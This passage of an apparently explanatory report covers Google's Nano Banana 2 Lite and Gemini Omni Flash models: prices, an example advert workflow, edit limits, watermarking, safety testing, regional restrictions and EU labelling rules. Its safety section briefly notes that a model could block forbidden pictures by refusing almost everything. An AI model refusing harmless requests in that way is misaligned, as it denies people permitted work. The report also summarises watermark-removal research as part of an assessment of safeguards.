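| 360p | 1,931 | $0.034 | $0.023 | – | – | – |
| 720p | 5,792 | $0.101 | $0.070 | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.40 |
| 1080p | 8,688 | $0.152 | $0.104 | $0.08 | $0.12 | $0.40 |
| 4K | 17,376 | $0.304 | $0.209 | – | $0.30 | $0.60 |

A 360p draft uses a third as many tokens as the same clip at 720p, so the shop can try three versions of a scene for the price of one 720p clip. DataNorth's *Google releases Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash with 4K video output* advises companies to test Google's claims about the speed and cost of drafts on their own prompts. Testing makes sense for speed, but the cost difference follows from the token counts.

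Drafts saved less money in version 1.1 than this suggests, because that version couldn't enlarge them. A developer who liked a draft had to pay for a new clip at the higher resolution.

Upscaling a 720p clip to 4K triples its price. The shop would pay an extra $1.39 for a ten-second clip in version 1.2, which is hard to justify for an advert people will watch on their phones.

Nangia announced version 1.2 on 5 November with "30% lower pricing". TrustList gives the new rate as $12 per million video tokens, down from $17.50, a cut of 31%. Ten seconds of video at 720p now cost about $0.70, the same as 21 pictures from Lite. A 15-second video, the new maximum length, costs $1.04, almost the same as a ten-second one cost in June.

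Developers got the lower price automatically, because Google now sends version 1.1 requests to version 1.2 and charges the new rate for them. Older price guides are out of date. Adi's was accurate for 1.1, but a reader using it today would overestimate the video bill by 46%.

Google launched Omni in June at the same price as Veo 3.1 Fast. If Veo's August prices still apply, the price cut makes Omni about 30% cheaper than Fast at 720p and 4K, and 13% cheaper at 1080p. Veo 3.1 Standard costs nearly six times as much as Omni at 720p.

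Veo 3.1 Lite is still cheaper than Omni, at five cents a second for 720p. A developer who needs thousands of simple clips and doesn't plan to edit them could cut the cost by more than a quarter by using it.

Retries can affect the total cost more than these price differences do. The creator who needed seven attempts to get a usable bridge jump from Omni's first version would have spent about $7.10 if each clip lasted ten seconds. The same seven clips would cost $4.87 with version 1.2. A model that got the scene right in two attempts could cost three times as much per second and still be cheaper overall.

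## Using the two models together

Google suggests drafting pictures with Nano Banana 2 Lite and animating the best one with Gemini Omni Flash. A draft costs about three cents, while a ten-second clip cost about a dollar at launch, so getting the picture right before making any video saves money.

### From draft pictures to a finished clip

Suppose the furniture shop wants a ten-second advert for its armchair. The work would go like this:

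1. The shop's program sends Lite a prompt and a few photographs of the chair, and repeats the request until it has 40 pictures of the chair in a living room.
2. Somebody at the shop picks the best one.
3. The program sends that picture to Omni with a description of the movement, such as a slow push towards the chair in one continuous shot.
4. The program receives a clip and an identifier for it.
5. To change the clip, the program sends the identifier with a short instruction, such as a request for warmer light. It gets back a new clip with its own identifier.

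A person can also do all this by typing into Google AI Studio, as *Google pairs Nano Banana update with video API* points out.

The program should request a picture from Lite in the same aspect ratio as the final video. Omni makes only widescreen (16:9) and upright (9:16) clips, but Lite may return a square picture, which Omni would have to crop or extend at the sides. Lite's 1K limit is sufficient because its widescreen pictures are slightly larger than a 720p frame.

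The shop can use the picture as the clip's starting frame or as a reference. A starting frame makes more sense if the shop chose the picture for its composition. A reference is better for showing the same chair in several rooms. In either case, Google recommends describing the movement of the camera, the subject and the surroundings, because vague prompts such as "make it move" give duller results.

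Agentpedia describes two ways to pass a picture from Lite to Omni. It recommends that the program take the picture out of Lite's reply and send it to Omni. Alternatively, the program can send Omni only the picture's identifier, and Google retrieves the picture from the session. Google allows developers to mix models in one session, but Agentpedia knew of no official example that passes a picture to Omni by identifier. Sending the picture itself is safer and lets the shop retouch it first.

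### Google's demonstration apps

Google released three example apps that developers can copy and change in AI Studio. One of them, Omni product studio, does roughly what the shop needs. The user uploads a product photo, Lite turns it into a set of advertising pictures, and Omni turns those into video.

Space Lift does something similar for interior design. The user uploads a photograph of a room, and Lite redesigns it in several styles. When the user likes a design, they tap a button and Omni makes a video of the new room. The video is best used to judge the mood of a design, since Omni has to make up any part of the room that the picture doesn't show.

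The third app, Anywhere, puts the user's selfie in front of dozens of landmarks. Omni animates a picture only when the user clicks on it, which keeps the cost down. Two dozen pictures cost about 81 cents. At launch prices, animating one of them for ten seconds added $1.01, so animating all 24 would have added about $24.

### What Google stores between steps

The Interactions API stores every request and result by default. According to Google's *Interactions API*, records last 55 days for paying customers and one day for free users. Neither Lite nor Omni has a free tier on the Gemini API, so the 55-day period applies to both.

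The stored history contains the earlier prompts and clips, but some settings apply to only one request, and the developer must resend any that are still needed. These include the tools a model may use, any standing instructions and the generation settings, such as Lite's thinking level. The setting that tells Omni to animate a picture also doesn't carry over, which is convenient because the next request will usually be an edit.

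Developers who turn storage off can't make later edits or use background requests, which Google's *Interactions overview* says require storage. With a background request, the program gets a reply at once and collects the clip later. This is useful because a video can take more than a minute to generate, according to Google Cloud's *Edit videos*. Google Cloud keeps background requests for up to 14 days, so its business customers may have less time to collect their clips.

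The 55-day limit could be a problem for a shop that reuses its adverts. If it made a clip on 1 October, it could not revise the clip by its identifier after 25 November, when it was preparing for Christmas. It could upload and edit its own copy, except in places such as the UK, where Google probably still blocks edits to uploaded footage.

API Evangelist (2026), a commentary site for developers, objects to this design more broadly because the more a program depends on history that Google holds, the harder it is to move to another company's model. This hardly matters for an advert the shop finishes in an afternoon, but for a long campaign the shop should keep its own copies of every picture, clip and prompt.

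### The limit of three edits

At launch, Google said users could "stack up to three sequential edits", so the shop could change the light, then the rug, then the camera angle.

Google didn't explain what happens if someone tries a fourth edit. It's also unclear whether the three-edit limit still applies. The long list of restrictions in Google's guide to version 1.1 doesn't include it, and the reports on version 1.2 mention editing over several turns without giving a number. Until Google clarifies this, developers should plan for three edits and test a fourth before relying on it.

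The word "sequential" suggests that the limit is on the length of a chain of edits, so the shop could probably still make many versions of one clip. It could send the first clip's identifier with each of five instructions, each asking for a different wall colour. Every version would then be only one edit from the original, which would also keep errors from building up.

A developer who reaches the limit could try uploading the last clip and starting a new session. But Agentpedia says that Google blocks edits to uploaded footage in some places, including some US states. It warns that requests from those places return a "completed" status but no video or error. A program should therefore check that a video has arrived before telling the user that the edit worked.

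### A budget for 50 clips

Suppose the shop makes 2,000 draft pictures, picks 50 and turns each into a ten-second clip, which it edits twice. It makes each clip three times in all, so it pays for

50 clips × 3 versions × 10 seconds = 1,500 seconds of video

On Product Hunt, a site where people discuss new products, one early user asked whether editing one second of an eight-second video would mean paying for all eight. It would, because each edit produces a new clip and Google bills for all the video tokens in it. Changing that one second would have cost about 81 cents at launch.

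The bill for the shop's 50 clips, assuming that Lite's price has stayed the same, is:

| | June price | November price |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 draft pictures | $67.20 | $67.20 |
| 1,500 seconds of 720p video | $152.04 | $104.26 |
| Total | $219.24 | $171.46 |

Video made up 69% of the bill in June and makes up 61% at the November price. The edits cost $101 in June, more than all 2,000 pictures. The price cut in version 1.2 reduced the total by only 22%, because it didn't apply to the pictures.

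The split between picture and video spending depends on how many drafts the shop makes for each clip. In June, a clip with two edits cost $3.04, the same as about 90 pictures, and the shop made only 40. Agentpedia's example, which has far fewer drafts, is a 60-second product film made from ten pictures, six ten-second clips and three edits. Agentpedia budgets $9.34 for the film, with 96% going to video. At the November price, it would cost about $6.60. Agentpedia based its estimate on Google's price list, so it doesn't include failed clips.

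The stored history adds a little more to the cost. Agno's *Gemini Interactions*, a guide to using the API with Agno's software, notes that earlier turns still count as input even though the developer doesn't resend them. If Google charges for stored clips at the same rate as uploaded ones, the history adds about 9 cents to the first edit of a ten-second clip and about 17 cents to the second, because it then contains two clips. That comes to $13 for all 50 clips, though Google may charge less for cached history.

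The shop could save $33.60 by making its drafts in overnight batches. Agentpedia says batch prices aren't available through the Interactions API, so the program would have to use Google's older interface for this step. That shouldn't cause problems, since the drafts don't need a shared history.

Developers can also save money with version 1.2. *谷歌 Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash 发布* (杨, 2026) describes making and editing a clip at low resolution, then enlarging only the finished version. At 360p, the shop's 1,500 seconds would cost about $35. If Google charges its normal 720p rate for the enlarged clips, the final 500 seconds would cost another $35, bringing the video bill to about $70 instead of $104. However, small faults are harder to see at 360p.

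### Where the workflow breaks down

Any mistake in the chosen picture is likely to end up in the video. If Lite gives the armchair a fifth leg, nothing in the picture marks it as an error, so Omni may keep the leg through every edit, as happened with the wrongly twisted helix in K-Dense's DNA test.

Fixing the leg in the picture costs 3.4 cents, while fixing it in a ten-second clip cost about a dollar at launch and used up one of the three edits. The shop should therefore compare the picture closely with the real chair before making any video.

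Agentpedia advises against ever using Lite for this kind of correction. That seems too strict for a single small change, though Nano Banana 2.1 is the better choice if the first attempt fails.

The chair may not look right throughout the clip, even if the picture is perfect. At launch, Google acknowledged that characters could change when the scene changed or the camera panned. A person sitting in the armchair might have a slightly different face after the camera pans across the room. Slow movement in a single shot is probably the safest choice for a product or a person that viewers know well.

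Google promises better consistency in version 1.2. 杨 reports that this covers faces, clothes, brand colours and the lettering on packaging. TrustList found no independent test of the new version, but it says developers can supply up to six reference pictures to keep a subject consistent. The shop could use photographs of the real chair from several sides, so that Omni has fewer details to fill in.

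Choosing the pictures also takes time, which Google's prices don't include. At five seconds each, looking through 2,000 drafts would take almost three hours. If the shop paid somebody $25 an hour, that would cost about $69, slightly more than the drafts. Watching all 150 versions of the clips once would take 25 minutes.

An AI model could throw out the obvious failures, but a person would still need to check the finalists, since K-Dense's human reviewer found mistakes that its AI reviewers missed. Making fewer drafts may be better. The shop could start with ten pictures per clip and generate more only if none is good enough.

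### What early users do with the models

Google published statements from several companies that had early access or planned to offer the models. Most of the statements describe using one model, and none describes passing a picture from Lite to Omni.

Manus, which makes an AI agent, tested Lite for illustrating slide decks and web pages while the agent works. Its co-founder told Gerstenhaber that Lite's quality came close to Nano Banana 2's. Figma recommends Lite for trying out ideas quickly on its design canvas. A game developer quoted by Google DeepMind uses Lite to draw the game world as players explore it.

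For video, WPP tested Omni on product swaps and local versions of adverts. A creative director at invideo was most interested in combining it with footage from ordinary film crews. Adobe's statement about Firefly describes the company's general strategy more than any particular use.

The statements from Adobe, WPP, Figma and Manus contain no measurements, such as how many pictures or clips the companies made, how many they rejected or how much time they saved. Google also chose which statements to publish.

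Since the launch, other companies have made the two models easier to use in a workflow. The advertising software company AdGreetz announced in *Nano Banana 2 Lite and Gemini Omni Flash Are Here* that it had added both on launch day. AI-Flow's *Gemini Omni* describes a building block for visual workflows that outputs a clip and its identifier, so users can chain edits without writing code.

These are product notices, and Agentpedia's walkthrough is a tutorial based on Google's documentation. None of them includes results from a real campaign, such as the share of clips that needed remaking. A company planning to use the two models on a large scale would benefit from running a small trial first. Making and editing ten clips as in the shop's budget, including 400 drafts, would cost about $34 at the November price and let the company measure the rejection rate for its own products.

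## Watermarks, safety testing and restrictions

Google labels the two models' output with SynthID, an invisible watermark in the image or video itself, and C2PA credentials, a signed record attached to the file. Gerstenhaber told Google Cloud customers at launch that both labels are on by default for both models. Google has published much less about how well the models resist misuse.

### How SynthID works

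*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that Google DeepMind built to watermark pictures. A neural network called the encoder makes tiny changes to a picture's pixels after a model has finished it, so Google can use the encoder with any image model. A second network, the decoder, can later look for the pattern of these changes. By October 2025, the system had marked more than ten billion images and video frames.

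The pattern can also carry a short message, such as which model or customer a picture came from. SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partner companies, fits 136 bits into a 512-by-512-pixel picture.

The decoder gives each picture a score, and Google then has to decide how high a score counts as a match. Gowal and colleagues favour comparing the score with those of n pictures known to have no watermark:

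p = (1 + number of unmarked pictures scoring at least as high) / (n + 1)

If Google kept 9,999 unmarked pictures for comparison and four of them scored at least as high as the picture being tested, the p-value would be 5/10,000, or 0.0005. An unmarked picture would rarely score that high. A similar test uses pictures known to have the watermark. If a score is plausible for both groups, the detector can decline to answer.

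### How C2PA credentials work

C2PA stands for the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which maintains an open standard for recording how a file was made. The record includes a digital fingerprint of the file, and the company that made the file signs the record cryptographically. If someone changes the file, the fingerprint no longer matches.

The record is easy to lose because it is stored alongside the picture. A screenshot doesn't copy it, and many programs drop it when they convert or compress a file. Gowal and colleagues note that people often remove such data by accident.

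Suppose the furniture shop makes a sale poster with Nano Banana 2 Lite, adds the small print in design software and exports a new file. The export may lose the C2PA record, but the SynthID pattern should remain in the image.

Google DeepMind promises both SynthID watermarks and C2PA credentials on Omni clips from the Gemini app, Flow and YouTube. In its developer guide, *Generate and edit videos with Gemini Omni Flash*, Google promises only SynthID. Developers who need C2PA credentials should therefore check a finished file for them.

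### What a check can prove

| Result | SynthID | C2PA credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Label found | A tool that uses SynthID very probably made or edited the picture | The signer made the record, and the file hasn't changed since |
| No label found | The picture may be genuine, come from a model without SynthID or have lost its watermark | The file may never have had a record, or may have lost it |

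A picture can test positive for the watermark without being misleading. If the shop photographs a real armchair and has Lite brighten the wall behind it, the edited photo carries the same watermark as a wholly invented room. A negative result is even weaker evidence and doesn't prove that a picture is a real photograph.

People can check for SynthID by uploading a file to the Gemini app. In May, Google also listed Chrome and Search as places to check Omni videos, but Google DeepMind's product page still marked both as "coming soon" at the end of November.

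### How well the watermark survives

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O on 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of everyday change, including compression, colour changes and added noise. They set the detector so that it would wrongly flag about one unmarked picture in a thousand. The detector found 99.98% of the watermarks when the changes varied in strength and 99.72% when every change was at its most severe. The best rival system found 90.62% and 83.37% respectively.

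The hardest case was several severe changes at once, where SynthID-O found 98.06%. These are excellent results, but Google tested its own product, and the version it offers to partners may not perform exactly like the one used on Lite's pictures. The test also used still pictures, so it doesn't show how well the watermark survives in an Omni clip that a social network has compressed.

Watermarks also withstand everyday changes more easily than deliberate attacks. Gowal and colleagues write that "achieving perfect security is impossible" and that they aimed to make the main attacks difficult and expensive. In *UnMarker* (2025), an independent study, Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo attacked several watermarking schemes without access to their detectors. They cut the best detection rate to 43% for one class of watermark that researchers had considered especially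 robust. This suggests that a watermark will catch careless users more reliably than determined ones, though it doesn't give a failure rate for SynthID today.

An attacker might also forge a watermark to make a genuine photograph look AI-made. Gowal and colleagues describe one defence, in which a company keeps compact fingerprints of the pictures its models have made and accepts a watermark only if the picture matches a stored fingerprint. Storing the fingerprints costs money, and false matches become more common as the collection grows.

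Even a low rate of false alarms matters when a platform checks everything. If a share s of the pictures has a watermark, then at the rates in Google's test the chance that a flagged picture really has one is

0.9998s / (0.9998s + 0.001(1 − s))

A flagged picture actually has a watermark about 99% of the time when one picture in ten is watermarked, but only about half the time when one in a thousand is. A newspaper checking a suspicious picture can therefore trust a positive result more than a platform that scans every upload when few have watermarks. Google could set a stricter threshold for such scans, but they would then miss more watermarks.

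### What Google tested before release

In Lite's model card, Google describes automated and human checks during training, and red teaming, in which specialists deliberately try to make a model break the rules. Evaluators outside the development team also reviewed the model. The card's safety policies cover six kinds of content:

- child sexual abuse material
- hate speech
- dangerous content, such as encouragement of suicide
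- harassment
- sexually explicit content
- medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus

Google lists several protections against these, including filtering the training data, further training on human feedback and filters in its products.

For Omni, Google DeepMind added automated red teaming, which can try far more prompts than people can. Omni's filters check both the prompt and the finished video, and their rules vary by region. The company considered both deliberate misuse and harmful results from innocent requests.

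Neither the Lite card nor the May card for Omni reports how well any of this worked. Useful results would show both how often attempts to make forbidden pictures succeeded and how often the model refused harmless requests, because a model could block every forbidden picture by refusing almost everything. Neither card mentions testing by an outside organisation.

For further safety details, Google refers readers of Lite's card to the card for its base model, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026). That card reports safety scores, but the base model produces only text. One score covers the safety of what the model writes about a picture, so it doesn't show whether Lite will generate abusive images. Flash-Lite also met Google's child-safety thresholds for launch, which is reassuring about the base model, but Google added image output later, and Lite's card gives no corresponding result.

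### The argument from Gemini 3.1 Pro

Google also assessed whether Lite could pose severe risks. Google's Frontier Safety Framework sets "Critical Capability Levels", thresholds for dangers such as serious help with weapons or cyberattacks. Google tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, its most capable general model at the time, and found that it reached none of them. Lite is less capable than Pro, so Google concluded that Lite is unlikely to reach them either. It didn't report testing Lite itself against these levels.

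The argument is sound for those dangers. Helping someone plan a cyberattack takes knowledge and reasoning, and a small model that is worse than Pro at both should be less dangerous.

The main risks of an image model are deception, harassment and sexual pictures of real people. These risks depend on how realistic the pictures are, how well the model preserves a face and how often its filters fail. Pro's reasoning ability doesn't set an upper limit on any of these, because a model can be poor at chemistry and still be very good at putting a real person into a scene that never happened.

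This gap matters in practice because Lite is much better than the original Nano Banana at edits with several characters. That ability helps a children's author keep characters recognisable, but it could also help someone fake a group photograph. Google's red teams may well have tested for this, but the comparison with Pro is not a substitute for their results.

### Changing what people say

Omni can change the words a person speaks in an existing video. Google DeepMind disclosed this in May and said it was restricting the ability while it worked out how to offer it safely. Someone could misuse it to replace one answer in a real interview while keeping the speaker's face and surroundings.

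Google let people make videos with their own voice through Avatars, digital versions of themselves. News coverage confused Avatars with speech editing. The headline of The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model* (2026) included the phrase "avatar mode held back", but the summary below it correctly gave speech editing as the feature held back.

The restriction was still in force in late October, when the developer guide for version 1.1 listed voice editing as unsupported. Version 1.2 probably hasn't lifted it, since Oberoi reports that speech sounds more natural in the new version, but neither his report nor Google Cloud's notice for 1.2 announces speech editing. The guide needs checking again now that version 1.2 has replaced 1.1.

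Omni blocks edits to speech, but users could still make a misleading video by changing who appears to be speaking. Google DeepMind advertises that users can supply a video and a picture of a character, and the character will match the video's movement and dialogue. The rules on pictures of real people therefore matter as much as the rule on voices.

### People, children and regions

The October guide sets these limits on what developers can upload or edit:

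| What Google blocks | Where |
|---|---|
| Changing voices in a video | Everywhere |
| Uploading or editing images of "certain recognizable people" | Everywhere |
| Uploading or editing images that contain minors | European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK |
| Editing or extending uploaded videos | European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK |

Google doesn't define "certain recognizable people" in the guide. The phrase presumably covers politicians and celebrities, whom a filter can identify. The restriction may offer little protection to private people whose former partners or classmates upload their photographs, since a filter is unlikely to recognize them. Their protection depends mostly on the filters that block sexual or harassing content, and Google hasn't published how often those fail.

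Some regions have stricter rules on images of children. A British furniture shop, for example, couldn't upload a photograph of a child sitting in its armchair, while an American shop could if the request passed the other filters. The British shop also couldn't use Omni to edit video of its showroom, but it could upload a photograph of the empty showroom, have Omni animate it and then edit the resulting clip.

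In the guide, Google doesn't explain the regional differences. Privacy law is a likely reason, because an uploaded video can show passers-by who never agreed to appear in it.

### The objection to cheap, fast generation

A safe model can still make the internet worse if people use it to produce huge amounts of poor material. At current prices, $1,000 buys almost 30,000 pictures from Lite or about 1,400 ten-second clips from Omni at 720p. At 360p, which is good enough for many phone screens, it buys about 4,300 clips. An API makes mass production easier because a program can write the prompts and collect the results without anybody looking at them.

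Low-quality AI video was already a large problem before developers had Omni. In November 2025, the video-editing software company Kapwing opened a new YouTube account and found that 104 of the first 500 Shorts it was shown, or 21%, were low-quality AI videos. The figure isn't a reliable estimate for YouTube as a whole, because it comes from one account and relies on a subjective judgment of which videos were AI-made and poor, but it does show that such videos can reach ordinary viewers in large numbers.

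Lite probably adds little to the volume of AI-generated content, because cheaper image models already existed. Its speed also matters less than it seems, since a spammer can send many requests at once to a slow model. Omni is the greater concern because it has become cheaper since launch and is free in YouTube Shorts, where people can make a clip and publish it in the same place.

Deception is partly a separate problem. Someone making a false video of a politician needs only one convincing video and would hardly care whether it cost 70 cents or $70. Low prices matter more for fraud and spam, which depend on trying thousands of variations. They also matter for honest mistakes, because a channel that publishes a hundred explainers a day is unlikely to have an expert check them, and K-Dense's inaccurate science clips looked as professional as the accurate ones.

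Google relies on its rules, filters and labels. Its policy forbids using Omni for misinformation. Google DeepMind argues that tools of this kind lower the barriers to creative work and could improve education. Gowal and colleagues expect platforms to run watermark detectors on most of what people share online. A social network could then label AI-made videos automatically or let users see fewer of them.

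That would help against undisclosed AI material if platforms did it. But SynthID can't identify videos from models that don't use it, and it doesn't indicate quality. YouTube could correctly label every poor Omni clip and still recommend it to millions of people. How much of this material viewers see depends more on what platforms choose to promote and pay for than on the watermark.

### The European Union's labelling duty

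Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required labels on AI-made media since 2 August 2026. The EU postponed other parts of the Act this summer, including most rules for high-risk systems, but Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the EU did not change the substance of the labelling duty.

Companies whose systems were already on the market got a short extension for marking their output. Google released Omni to consumers in May and Lite in June, so the extension would have covered both. According to Usercentrics' *The EU AI Act Deal*, it ended on 2 December 2026, so the duty now applies to all systems. The Luxembourg industry federation FEDIL says companies don't have to label material they published before the rules took effect.

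Massa, Grech and Scicluna, of the law firm WH Partners, point out that the article binds both providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and a deployer uses one in its work. Their duties differ:

- Google, as a provider, must mark synthetic images, audio and video so that software can detect them as AI-made.
- A business that publishes a deepfake must tell people that it is artificial.

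The Act applies to companies outside the EU that offer their systems there. A firm that builds its own image app on Google's API may count as a provider too, and should check that its software doesn't strip Google's labels.

The Act requires marks that are effective, robust and readable across different systems, as far as is technically possible. SynthID is robust, but people depend on Google's detector to read it. Adding C2PA, an open standard that any company's software can read, is therefore a sensible way to meet the requirement, even though the C2PA record is easily lost. The European Commission has published guidelines on the duty, and COBALT, another law firm, notes that there is also a voluntary code of practice on marking AI-made content.

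An invisible watermark doesn't fulfil the deployer's duty, because viewers can't see it. The legal definition of a deepfake covers not only false videos of people but also realistic pictures of existing objects and places that would wrongly appear authentic. An advert showing the shop's real armchair in a room that never existed might qualify if it looks like an ordinary photograph, so a short visible notice would be the cautious choice. The duty is lighter for obviously artistic or satirical work, and it doesn't apply to people using AI privately.

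FEDIL puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, so 3% would be around $12 billion. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum under the Act is the lower of the two amounts.

The summer's changes also banned AI systems designed to make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban's grace period also ended on 2 December. Google already prohibits such content, so the ban adds legal force to its existing rule. The company has not yet published the rule's success rate for Lite.
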